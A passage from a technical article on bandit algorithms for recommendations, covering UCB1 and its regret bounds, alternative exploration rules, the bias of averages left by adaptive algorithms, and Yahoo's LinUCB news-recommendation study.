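The greedy rule would show A, but UCB1 shows B. B's score is high because ten evaluations are too few to estimate its average well. The score isn't a forecast, since it is higher than any possible rating. If B's average stayed at 0.5, UCB1 would show B for the next 48 rounds. B would then have 58 showings and a score just below A's, so UCB1 would show A next.

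With UCB1, a bad start no longer shuts an option out. The greedy rule failed when A started with a single 0 and B with a single 1. From the same start, UCB1 would show A again in round 7 even if B received only 1s after that. By then A's score, which is all bonus, would have grown to 1.89, while B's would have fallen to 1.85.

### Why a worse option stops appearing

The proof of the regret bound counts how often UCB1 shows a worse option whose gap is Δ, when the platform shows one option per round. If UCB1 shows this option instead of the best one, at least one of these statements must be true:

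- The best option's average is below its true mean by at least its bonus.
- The worse option's average is above its true mean by at least its bonus.
- The gap is smaller than twice the worse option's bonus.

If all three were false, the best option's score would be above its true mean. The worse option's score would be below its own true mean plus two bonuses, which is at most the best option's true mean. So UCB1 would not have chosen the worse option.

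The third statement becomes false once the worse option has enough showings. Twice its bonus is at most $2\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$, and this is no larger than Δ when

$$n \ge \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2}.$$

After that, UCB1 can show the option only if one of the averages is badly wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this. For an error in one direction, the bound is $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and putting in the bonus for ε gives $e^{-4\ln t} = t^{-4}$. The show counts depend on earlier evaluations, so the proof adds up this probability over every pair of show counts the two options could have. There are at most t² pairs and two kinds of error, which leaves a probability of at most 2/t² in round t. Over all rounds, these probabilities add up to no more than π²/3, or about 3.3. The expected number of showings is therefore at most

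$$\mathbb{E}[n_T] \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Each showing adds the gap Δ to the regret, so the option adds about 8 ln T/Δ in total. Halving the gap quadruples the number of showings but only doubles the regret, because each showing adds half as much.

If the two restaurants have true means of 0.6 and 0.5, the bound over a million rounds is about 11,000 showings of the worse restaurant, or a regret of about 1,100. The greedy rule's regret for the same pair is at least 20,000 on average if each restaurant starts with one rating.

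The bound on showings of the worse restaurant exceeds the total number of rounds until about round 7,100, so it is uninformative before then. The guaranteed regret drops below the greedy rule's minimum loss only after about 43,000 rounds. But UCB1 usually does better than its guarantee. If both restaurants' averages equalled their true means, their scores would balance after about 2,500 showings of the worse restaurant in a million rounds, for a regret of about 250.

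### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how much exploration a good rule needs. For options with yes/no evaluations, their answer depends on how hard it is to tell two means apart, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$d(x,y) = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

A rule must show an option with mean μ at least about

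$$\frac{\ln T}{d(\mu,\mu^*)}$$

times when T is large, where μ* is the best mean. This applies to any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the true means are. Without that condition the statement would be false. A rule that always shows A has no regret when A is best, but its regret is linear when A isn't.

The reason is similar to that for the two cities with restaurant D. Suppose B's mean is 0.5 in one city and slightly above 0.6 in another, and A's is 0.6 in both. A good rule must show B rarely in the first city and nearly always in the second, so it has to distinguish the two cities. The chance that n evaluations of B from the second city look like evaluations from the first is roughly $e^{-nd}$. Mistaking the second city for the first could cause a loss in nearly all T rounds, so this chance has to be about 1/T, and n therefore has to be about (ln T)/d.

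For means of 0.5 and 0.6, d is about 0.0204. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 680 showings of the worse option, which gives a regret of 68. UCB1's regret grows logarithmically, as the bound does, but the regret it guarantees not to exceed is 16 times higher.

The difference is much larger for options that people rarely click. The table lists how many times the worse option was shown in a million rounds.

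| True means | Lai–Robbins bound | UCB1, if the averages equal the true means | UCB1's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 680 | 2,500 | 11,000 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 4,400 | 114,000 | over a million |

UCB1's bonus is sized for evaluations that vary as much as possible between 0 and 1. The evaluations of a link with a 1% click rate are almost all 0, so their average is much more precise than the bonus allows for. Auer and colleagues also tested UCB1-Tuned, which estimates the variance and reduces the bonus when the variance is low. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, but they couldn't prove a regret bound for it.

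A later rule, KL-UCB, calculates the score directly from d. For an option with average m after n showings, the score is the highest mean q for which $n\,d(m,q)$ is at most about ln t. After a million rounds, an option that has averaged 0.01 over 10,000 showings scores about 0.016 under KL-UCB and 0.063 under UCB1. KL-UCB reaches the Lai–Robbins bound for yes/no evaluations.

The bound applies as T grows without limit, so a rule can do better over a realistic number of rounds. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, simulated recommendations of the ten most-rated films in the MovieLens 100K dataset, counting a rating of at least 4 stars as a success. After 20,000 rounds, UCB1 had a regret of 643. Rules that reach the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run, including KL-UCB, had 53% to 81% of the regret that the formula gives. The figure of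 680 showings is therefore a useful benchmark, but a good rule might use fewer.

### Why the bonus grows with the logarithm of time

While UCB1 isn't showing an option, that option's average and show count stay the same, but its bonus keeps growing because ln t does. Since ln t has no upper limit, UCB1 eventually shows every option again.

With a fixed number η in place of 2 ln t, the score of an unshown option never changes. Suppose η is 1 and both restaurants start with five ratings. With probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, all five of A's ratings are 0, which gives A a score of √(1/5), or 0.45. B's score will settle near 0.5. If it never drops below 0.45, A never appears again, and the platform loses 0.1 in every round. A larger η makes this less likely but still possible, so expected regret is still linear, as it was with the moderately optimistic customers on the review site.

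Exploration only needs to grow logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) explains this with a rule that shows each option s times and then settles on one. Exploration adds regret proportional to s, and settling on the wrong option adds regret proportional to T. The chance of choosing wrongly falls exponentially with s, so s has to be of order ln T to keep the expected regret from a wrong choice small. Exploring much more than that adds more regret than it prevents.

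The bonus can use a constant level if the platform knows the number of rounds, T, in advance, but a constant chosen without regard to T fails. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that a constant level of 2 ln T reaches the Lai–Robbins bound when the noise is normally distributed.

### Other ways to explore

The best-known alternatives to UCB1 differ mainly in how they decide when to show an option that looks worse.

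**Explore-then-commit** shows all options equally often during a test and then shows only the winner, even if the test left doubt about the others. Companies do this when they run an A/B test of two web page layouts and keep the better one.

The length of the test is hard to choose. With means of 0.6 and 0.5, showing each restaurant 500 times adds 50 to the expected regret and leaves about a 0.07% chance of choosing the wrong one. Over a million rounds, expected regret is about 120, which is probably lower than UCB1's. But if the means are 0.51 and 0.49, the same test picks the wrong restaurant 26% of the time, and expected regret is about 5,300. Over ten million rounds it rises to about 53,000, while UCB1 guarantees expected regret of at most about 6,400 for this gap.

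Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, calculated the lowest possible long-run regret for two options whose evaluations follow normal distributions with variance 1. The figures below are multiples of (ln T)/Δ.

| Strategy | Gap unknown | Gap known |
|---|---|---|
| Test of fixed length, then commit | No suitable length | 4 |
| Test that ends when the evidence is strong enough, then commit | 4 | 1 |
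| No commitment | 2 | ½ |

Committing at least doubles the regret, even when the data determine the length of the test. When the gap is unknown, one reason is that a test that shows both options equally often leaves both averages equally uncertain. If the platform instead keeps showing the leader, it soon has an almost exact estimate of the leader's mean, and only the other average remains uncertain. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) uses this idea in an algorithm that runs a short test, shows the winner for a while to measure it accurately, and then tests the others again before the final choice. This achieves the best long-run rate.

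**Epsilon-greedy** usually shows the option with the highest average, but with probability ε it picks an option at random. If ε stays at 0.1 and there are two restaurants, the worse one appears in at least 5% of rounds forever. With a gap of 0.1, regret grows linearly and reaches at least 5,000 after a million rounds.

Auer and colleagues fix this by reducing ε in proportion to 1/t. With N options, they set $\varepsilon_t = cN/(d^2 t)$, capped at 1, where c is a constant and d is no larger than the smallest gap. Regret then grows logarithmically if c is large enough, but the platform has to know a lower bound on the smallest gap beforehand. With two restaurants, c = 5 and d = 0.1, the platform chooses at random for the first 1,000 rounds, and random exploration shows the worse restaurant about 4,000 times in a million rounds.

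In simulations with two or ten options and 100,000 rounds, Auer and colleagues found that a well-tuned version of this rule almost always performed best. But no single value of c worked reasonably well on every problem, and a poorly chosen value usually made performance fall quickly. The rule also did worse with many inferior options whose means were very different, because it explores very poor options as often as promising ones. In most cases, UCB1-Tuned performed about as well as the well-tuned rule without needing a choice of c.

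**Thompson sampling** shows each option with the probability that it is the best. For yes/no evaluations, the usual version starts by treating every mean from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the distribution for an option's mean is a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1. In each round, the algorithm draws one number from each option's distribution and shows the option with the highest draw.

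At round 110, A has 60 successes out of 100 and B has 5 out of 10. Thompson sampling would show B with a probability of about 25%, while UCB1 shows B for certain. Thompson sampling uses no explicit bonus. As evidence against B builds up, B's distribution narrows and high draws from it become rare, so the algorithm shows B less often.

Useful guarantees for Thompson sampling came almost eighty years after Thompson's article. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) proved a regret bound of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³ for two options. In *Thompson Sampling* (2012), Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved that the algorithm reaches the Lai–Robbins bound for yes/no evaluations. The proof is harder than UCB1's because the draws aren't optimistic. Even after many evaluations, the best option's draw is below its true mean about half the time. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore had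 to show separately that the algorithm is very unlikely to neglect the best option for long.

### Showing several options at once

UCB1 extends easily to a page with K places if the platform receives an evaluation of each option shown and the value of the page is the sum of those evaluations. The platform calculates the same scores and shows the K options with the highest scores. Kveton, Wen and colleagues study a more general version in *Matroid Bandits* (2014), which also allows restrictions such as at most one film per genre. They prove that each worse option adds at most about 16 ln T/Δ to the regret.

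When the benchmark is the best set of K options, the relevant gap is between an option outside the set and the worst option in it. Suppose A, B and C have means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. With one place, the platform has to learn that A is better than B. With two places, the best page contains both, so the platform only has to learn that C is worse than B, which is easier because the gap is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The corresponding lower bound, which Anantharam and colleagues proved in 1987, replaces μ* in the Lai–Robbins formula with the K-th best mean. For C, the bound is about 170 showings in a million rounds, which gives a regret of about 34.

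Exploration is also cheaper because one slot can test a doubtful option while the others show good ones. But it now matters which options appear together. Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2015), in *Optimal Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, give an example with means of 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07 and two places on the page:

| Page in round 1 | Page in round 2 | Total regret |
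|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.09 | 0.08 and 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 and 0.08 | 0.10 and 0.07 | 0.03 |

Both sequences show each of the two worse options once. The first has more regret because it puts both on the same page, which pushes out the best option as well as the second-best. So knowing how often each worse option was shown is no longer enough to determine the regret, although it was enough when the page had only one place.

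Thompson sampling mostly avoids such pages because it draws a random score for each option separately. If two worse options each appear with probability of order 1/t in round t, they appear together with probability of order 1/t², so the expected number of pages showing both stays finite over all rounds. Komiyama and colleagues use this to prove that showing the options with the K highest draws reaches the lower bound of Anantharam and colleagues. They couldn't prove the same for KL-UCB, whose scores might rise and fall together, although it appeared to reach the bound in their simulations.

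Some restrictions make it impossible to judge options one by one, such as when the options are roads that have to form a complete route. *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Kveton, Ashkan and colleagues, 2014) analyses an algorithm that gives each option a UCB1-style score and then chooses the permitted set with the highest total. If Δ is now the gap between the best set and the next best, regret is at most of order NK ln T/Δ, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor for all such problems. Whatever the gap, regret is at most of order √(NKT ln T).

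### Where the guarantee stops

UCB1's guarantee requires values between 0 and 1 and a fixed mean for each option. The evaluations don't have to be independent, as long as an option's next evaluation has the same expected value whatever its earlier evaluations were. Auer and colleagues left open whether their methods would work if the means changed.

UCB1 can be very slow to detect a change. Suppose the leading restaurant has a mean of 0.6 and C has a mean of 0.2. After a million rounds, UCB1 has shown C about 170 times and will not show it again for roughly 80,000 rounds. If C's mean rises to 0.9 just after it is shown, the platform loses an average of 0.3 per round until it shows C again, or about 25,000 in total.

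The evaluations also have to be honest. Suppose restaurant A has a true mean of 0.6 and the only other restaurant has a mean of 0.5. If a rival replaces every evaluation of A with a 0, UCB1 will show A only about 110 times in a million rounds, so about 110 fake evaluations are enough to cause a regret of nearly 100,000. UCB1's exploration protects against bad luck only because further evaluations can correct the average, and fake ones don't.

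Even with honest evaluations, the guarantee covers regret and not the accuracy of the averages, which UCB1 leaves biased.

Finally, UCB1 needs the number of options to be small compared with the number of rounds. It shows every option once before it begins to choose, so a site with a million videos uses its first million showings to try each video once. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), UCB's worst-case regret with N options and T rounds is at most of order √(NT), apart from logarithmic factors, and every algorithm has regret of at least order √(NT) on some problem. If we ignore constants, 1,000 options and a million rounds give a loss of about 0.03 per round. With a million options, the loss per round doesn't shrink over that time. A platform of that size has to use what it learns about one option to judge others, as LinUCB does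 by estimating values from the features of users and articles.

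## How a recommendation algorithm biases the averages it leaves behind

Once an algorithm has run for a while, the platform has an average and a show count for every option. An analyst may want to use them for something other than choosing the next page, such as deciding which restaurants to drop or telling a seller how well a product did. But the averages are usually too low, because the algorithm decides how often to show an option based on its early evaluations.

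### A second chance only after a success

Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the platform shows it a second time only if the first showing succeeds. The three possible records are a single failure, a success followed by a failure, and two successes.

| Evaluations | Probability | Empirical mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 1, then 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected empirical mean is 0.5/4 + 1/4 = 0.375, although the true mean is 0.5. If the first evaluation is 0, the platform never shows the option again, so the average stays at 0. If the first evaluation is 1, the second lowers the average to an expected 0.75. If the platform always showed the option twice, the average after a first evaluation of 0 would rise to an expected 0.25, and the overall expected average would be 0.5.

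The individual evaluations are sound. With 1,000 such options, the platform would expect 1,500 showings and 750 successes, so the overall success rate would be right. The error appears when the platform computes a separate average for each option, because the options that started badly then count as much as the others despite having half as many evaluations.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias of an option's average m when its show count is n:

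$$\mathbb{E}[m] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, n)}{\mathbb{E}[n]}.$$

The covariance is positive if the average and the show count tend to be high together. In the example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected show count is 1.5, so the bias is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125. If the platform fixes the show count in advance, the covariance and the bias are both 0.

### Why favouring good options lowers their averages

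Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the same thing happens under most of the usual algorithms. Their theorem has two conditions:

- **Exploit.** If the algorithm would show an option next, it would also do so if that option's average were higher and everything else were the same, including its show count.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the algorithm doesn't show an option, that option's evaluations have no effect on which of the others it shows.

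Under these conditions, after any fixed number of rounds, the expected empirical mean of every option is at most its true mean. The two are equal only if the number of times the option is shown doesn't depend on its own evaluations. With only two options, the second condition is unnecessary. The theorem also assumes that true means are fixed and evaluations are independent. It covers the greedy rule, epsilon-greedy and UCB-type rules, and Nie and colleagues extend it to Thompson sampling.

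The best option's average is also too low, and its bias can be the largest. Suppose the greedy rule shows restaurants A and B once each, with true means of 0.6 and 0.5, and then shows the one with the higher score again, choosing A if they tie. The paper's formulas give a bias of −0.06 for A and −0.05 for B. If A gets a 0 and B gets a 1, A isn't shown again, so its average stays at 0.

Over a longer run, the size of the bias depends on how much a few bad evaluations reduce an option's chances of another showing. Shin and colleagues simulated three options with true means of 1, 2 and 3 and normally distributed evaluations with a standard deviation of 1. These are the biases after 200 rounds, averaged over 10,000 runs:

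| True mean | UCB-type rule | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.291 | −0.081 |
| 2 | −0.363 | −0.262 |
| 3 | −0.006 | −0.106 |

Under the UCB-type rule, the best option's average was almost exactly right, because the rule soon showed it nearly all the time. The middle option had the largest bias under both rules. In this test, an analyst who compared the averages would have overestimated the best option's lead over the second-best.

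The greedy rule is worse because it may never return to an option. After 1,000 rounds with two options, Nie and colleagues still found a bias of about −0.2, again with a standard deviation of 1.

### Stopping on good news and reporting the winner

The theorem applies when the analyst chooses both the option and the time of measurement in advance. Practitioners often stop an experiment because the results look good and then report the winner. Both habits push the average up, which is why Shin and colleagues call the title of the earlier paper misleading for practitioners.

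The bias is upward if the platform instead stops showing the option that succeeds half the time after its first success, with at most two showings. The average is 1 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0.625. This is as far above the true mean as the first example was below it. The average is biased upward because a success on the first showing ends the test before a later failure can lower the average. Without a limit on the number of showings, the expected average would be about 0.69.

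Reporting only the option with the highest average also tends to overstate its success rate, even if the platform shows every option equally often. Suppose ten options all succeed half the time and each gets 100 showings. Each average is unbiased and has a standard error of 0.05, but the highest of the ten has an expected value of about 0.58. A seller who relied on that figure would overestimate how often the option will succeed later.

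Shin and colleagues define optimistic sampling, stopping and choosing by what would happen if one of an option's evaluations had been higher. A sampling rule is optimistic if the option would be shown at least as often, a stopping rule if the experiment would end no later, and a choosing rule if the option would be at least as likely to be the one reported. Optimistic sampling alone gives a negative bias, and optimistic stopping or choosing alone gives a positive one. When they occur together, the bias can be positive or negative.

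The lil'UCB algorithm searches for the best option, stops when it has shown one option a set multiple of the number of times it has shown all the others combined, and reports that option. The data therefore affect which options it shows, when it stops and which option it reports. Shin and colleagues prove that, with these three effects combined, the reported option's average is always biased upwards. The same kind of confidence bonus can thus produce averages that are too low for an option chosen in advance and measured after a fixed time, but too high for a winner reported when the data trigger a stop.

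The direction of the bias also depends on which results the analyst looks at. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) describes a company that tests several prototypes of an online service and keeps those whose average revenue crosses a threshold. Over all possible outcomes, each prototype's average is too high. The averages of the discarded prototypes are too low, however, so an analyst would be wrong to conclude that those prototypes are even worse than they look. The same happens in the example with at most two showings, where the true mean is 0.5. The expected average is 0.625 overall, but the average is 0 for an option that never succeeded.

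### How large the bias is under UCB1

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the size of the bias for UCB1 and similar rules. They measure the error in an option's average in units of its standard error:

$$Z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(m-\mu)}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of a single evaluation. If Z is −1, the average is one standard error too low. With a fixed number of independent evaluations, the expected value of Z would be 0.

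Their result covers rules that show the option with the highest value of $m + f_t/\sqrt{n}$. For UCB1, $f_t$ is √(2 ln t). When the number of rounds T is large,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \approx -\frac{\sigma}{f_T}\,c,$$

and the factor c depends on the option's position:

- c = 1 for an option that is worse than the best.
- c = 1 − 1/k for one of k options tied for best.
- c = 0 for an option that is the only best one, where the bias is much smaller than σ/f_T.

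For two tied options with a standard deviation of 1, the expected error under UCB1 after T rounds is −0.5/√(2 ln T). That is about −0.095 after a million rounds and −0.067 after a trillion, so a millionfold increase in rounds shrinks the error by less than a third.

With UCB1's usual bonus, this theorem requires the noise to have a standard deviation below 1. Evaluations between 0 and 1 easily meet this requirement because their standard deviation is at most 0.5. For two tied restaurants with a mean of 0.5, the expected error after a million rounds is therefore about −0.048.

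### The effective exploration rate

The covariance formula explains where this result comes from. What matters is how strongly the show count responds when an average is too high or too low by chance. Wang and colleagues measure this with the effective exploration rate. For a rule whose score is a function I(m, n) of the average and the show count, it is

$$\Gamma = -2n^{3/2}\,\frac{\partial I/\partial n}{\partial I/\partial m}.$$

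With UCB1's score, Γ is $f_T$, the numerator of the bonus. If an option's average rises by $1/\sqrt{n}$, its show count has to grow by a fraction of about 2/Γ before the shrinking bonus brings the score back to its old level. A lucky or unlucky run of evaluations therefore changes the show count less when Γ is higher.

After a million rounds Γ is about 5.3, so this share is about 38%. After a trillion rounds it is still about 27%. The bonus has to grow slowly to keep regret low, so it never becomes very large compared with the random error in the averages. This is why the error shrinks only as 1/√(log T).

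The share also depends on where the additional showings come from, which is why the factor c is needed. A worse option's additional showings can come from the best option, which has so many that the loss hardly matters, so the response isn't reduced. If two options are tied, the showings one gains come from the other, whose bonus then grows, and this halves the response. A single best option already has nearly all the showings, so a lucky run can't give it many more.

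Multiplying these pieces together gives the bias of the average itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[m]-\mu \approx -\frac{2c\,\sigma^2}{\Gamma\sqrt{n}}.$$

Measured in standard errors, this is twice the expected value of Z. When an average is low, the show count tends to be low too, so multiplying by the square root of the actual count makes the worst errors look smaller.

### Tied, worse and uniquely best options

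The table applies these formulas to restaurants with yes/no ratings after a million rounds of UCB1. In the first row, both restaurants have a mean of 0.5. In the other two rows, the means are 0.5 and 0.6.

| Restaurant | Showings | Standard error | Bias of the average | Expected Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied for best | 500,000 | 0.0007 | −0.00007 | −0.048 |
| Worse by 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.01 | −0.002 | −0.095 |
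| Only best | 997,500 | 0.0005 | Negligible | Negligible |

Wang and colleagues are most concerned about ties, where the bias is still about a tenth of the standard error after half a million evaluations. An analyst would expect it to be far smaller. For a worse option, they show that the bias is of the same order as the square of the standard error and conclude that the main problem is the small number of evaluations.

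That comparison slightly understates the bias for worse options. The bias is about 2/Δ times the squared standard error, where Δ is the gap, so with a gap of 0.1 the multiplier is 20. At any given number of rounds, the expected Z of a worse option is twice that of one of two tied options. A tie is unusual because the bias remains noticeable even with a very large sample.

The biases in the table are all small in absolute terms, and a site that displays ratings to one decimal place could ignore them. They matter more when an analyst tests whether an option meets a standard, because a small bias can still be large relative to the standard error.

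### Tests and confidence intervals

Suppose a site removes restaurants whose average is significantly below a required level. Because the averages are too low, the usual one-sided test at the 5% level wrongly removes more than the intended 5% of restaurants that are exactly at the required level.

Wang and colleagues give an example with three tied options, 1,000 rounds of UCB1 and a standard deviation of 0.99. A test for whether an option is below the required level has a false-alarm rate of 6.8% instead of 5%, and the rate is still about 6.6% after 10,000 rounds. At the 1% level, the false-alarm rate is nearly 1.5%. A test for whether an option is above the required level is too cautious, with a rate of about 3.2% instead of 5%.

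In a two-sided test, the extra false alarms on one side cancel the missing ones on the other, leaving only a smaller error, so the ordinary symmetric confidence interval has almost the right coverage. Wang and colleagues prove these results for normally distributed evaluations, and it isn't clear how well the figures carry over to clicks and star ratings.

Under UCB1, each option's show count settles close to a predictable number as T grows. *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024) uses this property, called stability, to show that ordinary confidence intervals become exact in the long run.

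Some rules with better regret guarantees are unstable. The MOSS algorithm removes the extra logarithmic factor from UCB1's worst-case regret by giving no bonus to an option that has already had more than its equal share of all T showings. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) prove in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* that MOSS and eight related rules are unstable. When options are tied, their show counts can differ greatly from one run to the next, and in simulations the averages didn't follow a normal distribution. In that case, an analyst can't rely on the ordinary confidence interval or the 2026 formula.

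Explore-then-commit can fail for the same reason. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, consider an experiment with two equally good options, where a test phase is followed by a phase that strongly favours the leader. The averages are approximately normal if the test takes up a vanishing share of all rounds, but not if it takes up half of them, however long the experiment runs.

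### Less bias costs more regret

A platform can reduce the bias by making the bonus larger, but it then shows worse options more often. For the rules that Wang and colleagues study, regret is approximately

$$f_T^2 \sum_a \frac{1}{\Delta(a)},$$

where the sum covers the worse options. The expected Z is proportional to $1/f_T$, so its product with the square root of regret approaches a constant. Halving the expected error therefore quadruples the regret.

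Suppose two restaurants are tied with a mean of 0.6 and a third has a mean of 0.5. Over a million rounds of UCB1, regret is about 280 and the expected Z of each tied restaurant is about −0.047. Doubling the bonus brings the expected Z closer to zero, at about −0.023, but raises regret to about 1,100.

A platform probably has little reason to accept this just to improve its one-sided tests, since it could correct the tests afterwards or collect separate data. The result is more useful as a warning to people who tune algorithms that a smaller bonus, which often lowers regret in practice, also makes the averages less reliable. The trade-off applies to this family of rules, and other rules might offer a better compromise.

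### What an analyst can do about it

Researchers have paid less attention to biased averages than to the reliability of tests. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, reviewed 36 health studies of experiments that change their treatment allocation as results arrive. Of the 35 studies in which the bias of the estimates was relevant, only eight measured it. The false-alarm rate of the tests was measured in 23 of 32 studies.

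Several remedies exist, but some don't work with a deterministic rule such as UCB1.

| Remedy | Works with UCB1? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | Yes | Showings whose results the algorithm never uses |
| Adaptively weighted estimator | No | Known show probabilities that are always above zero |
| Rerunning the algorithm in simulation | Yes | An exact copy of the algorithm |
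| The 2026 formula | Yes | The standard deviation and the number of tied options |

The simplest way to avoid this bias is a randomised holdout. The platform sets aside some rounds, chooses options at random in them, and withholds the results from the algorithm. How often each option is shown in these rounds then doesn't depend on the evaluations, so the averages from them are unbiased under any algorithm.

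The main drawback is lower precision. If a site with 100 options sets aside 10,000 of a million rounds for evaluation, each option gets about 100 evaluations and a standard error of up to 0.05. Reducing that to 0.01 would take 250,000 rounds, a quarter of the total. If the options fall short of the best one by 0.1 on average, the 10,000 rounds add 1,000 to the regret and the 250,000 rounds add 25,000.

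Nie and colleagues tested a different kind of holdout, in which every showing produces two evaluations and the algorithm receives only one. This removed the bias but left half the data out of the estimate. In their short experiments, the estimate's mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than that of the ordinary average.

An estimator that accounts for the algorithm's choices gave better results. It computes the true means that best explain the evaluations, given the sequence of choices. In runs of 8 to 40 rounds, it removed at least 82% of the bias. But the algorithm has to add random noise to its scores as it runs, so the method can't correct data that plain UCB1 has already collected.

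*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows how favoring the leading option biases averages, using an example with two equally good options. Each is shown with probability 0.5 in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, the leader is shown with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. First-half results make up about 36% of an option's final data if it leads at halftime, but about 83% if it trails. Later data therefore dilutes a lucky start more than an unlucky one, so each option's final average is too low in expectation.

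Weighting each evaluation by one over its show probability removes this bias. But an evaluation from a round with a show probability of 0.1 then gets a weight of 10, so the estimate is very noisy in runs where the option fell behind and was rarely shown. Hadad and colleagues add a second weight to even out the noise. In one version, this weight is proportional to the square root of the show probability, which reduces the combined weight from 10 to about 3.2. The estimates then become approximately normal even if the show probabilities never converge.

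UCB1 shows each option with probability 0 or 1, so there is nothing to weight in the rounds where it doesn't show an option. The platform could estimate the probabilities from past show counts, but Hadad and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee normally distributed estimates. Even a randomised algorithm has to keep its show probabilities from falling too fast, so it must explore more than the lowest-regret rules do. In Hadad and colleagues' simulations, the confidence intervals had roughly the right coverage, but the ordinary average often had a lower mean squared error.

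An analyst with UCB1 data can instead use the wider confidence intervals from Slivkins's argument, which hold simultaneously for every number of times an option might have been shown. The analyst doesn't need to know the probability that each option was shown, only that evaluations have upper and lower limits, as ratings do. But these intervals are often much wider than necessary.

**Rerunning the algorithm** in simulation can make confidence intervals narrower. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) test a possible value for an option's mean by simulating the whole experiment many times with that value. They reject the value if the average from the real experiment would be unusual among the simulated averages. The confidence interval consists of the values they don't reject.

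The simulation also needs means for the other options. In an explore-then-commit example, using their observed averages made false alarms up to 12% more frequent than intended. Cho and colleagues therefore raise those averages slightly, which gives the tested option fewer simulated showings and makes the test more cautious. They prove that the false-alarm rate is then correct in the long run for both UCB and explore-then-commit. They also reanalysed a survey experiment with 1,000 responses on the wording of ballot proposals. For the three least popular proposals, the intervals were up to about half as wide as the original ones, but some intervals for popular proposals were slightly wider.

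**The 2026 formula** takes the least work and needs no show probabilities or extra data. For an option tied for best, the analyst adds $(\sigma/f_T)(1-1/k)$ to Z and runs the usual one-sided test. With three tied options, 1,000 rounds and a standard deviation of 0.99, the correction is about 0.18.

The factor depends on k, the number of tied options, which the data may not show. It is 0 for a single best option, 1/2 for two tied options and 2/3 for three. Exact ties are probably rare, but Wang and colleagues conjecture that options behave as if tied when their gaps are much smaller than $f_T/\sqrt{T}$. After a million rounds that threshold is about 0.005, so two restaurants with means of 0.600 and 0.6005 might need the correction for a tie. The proof doesn't cover near-ties or the additional error from estimating σ and k.

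The formula also assumes that true means don't change, so it doesn't apply to an option like restaurant C, which improved while it wasn't being shown. A holdout spread evenly over the rounds would include some of C's good rounds, and the holdout average for C would be an unbiased estimate of C's time average.

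## Yahoo's front page: learning from logged recommendations

In 2009, Yahoo ran a randomised holdout on its front page, showing randomly chosen news articles on a share of visits. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used the logs of these visits to test LinUCB, a UCB-type rule based on features of readers and articles. They estimated that it would get 12.5% more clicks than a rule that treats all readers alike. They made this estimate entirely from the logs, without using LinUCB to choose articles for live visitors.

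### The Today Module

The experiment concerned the Today Module, the most prominent panel on the page. Human editors refreshed its pool of articles every hour. The panel listed four articles and displayed one in a large "story" position with a picture and a summary. The task was to choose that article. News goes out of date quickly and many visitors were new, so the site had little time to learn about any one article or reader.

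Li and colleagues used about 4.7 million random visits from 1 May to tune each algorithm and about 36 million from the week of 3 to 9 May to compare them. The random visits lost Yahoo clicks, since readers in the comparison clicked on random articles about 37% less often than on those chosen by epsilon-greedy.

Yahoo had about 100 features for each article and over 1,000 for each reader, including age, gender, location and past activity on its sites. Li and colleagues compressed each set to six numbers. Five of a reader's numbers measure how closely that person resembles each of five groups of readers, and the sixth is always 1.

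### How clicks on one article inform estimates for another

LinUCB assumes that an option's expected value is a weighted sum of its features. It estimates the weights from past clicks and gives an option with features x the score

$$x^\top\hat\theta + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

The first term is the estimated click rate, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by α. The matrix A starts as the identity matrix and grows by $xx^\top$ with each showing.

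Suppose there are two features, sport and politics, and α is 1. The platform has shown one article about sport and one about politics, but never a third article that is half about each.

| Article | Features | Showings | Clicks | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
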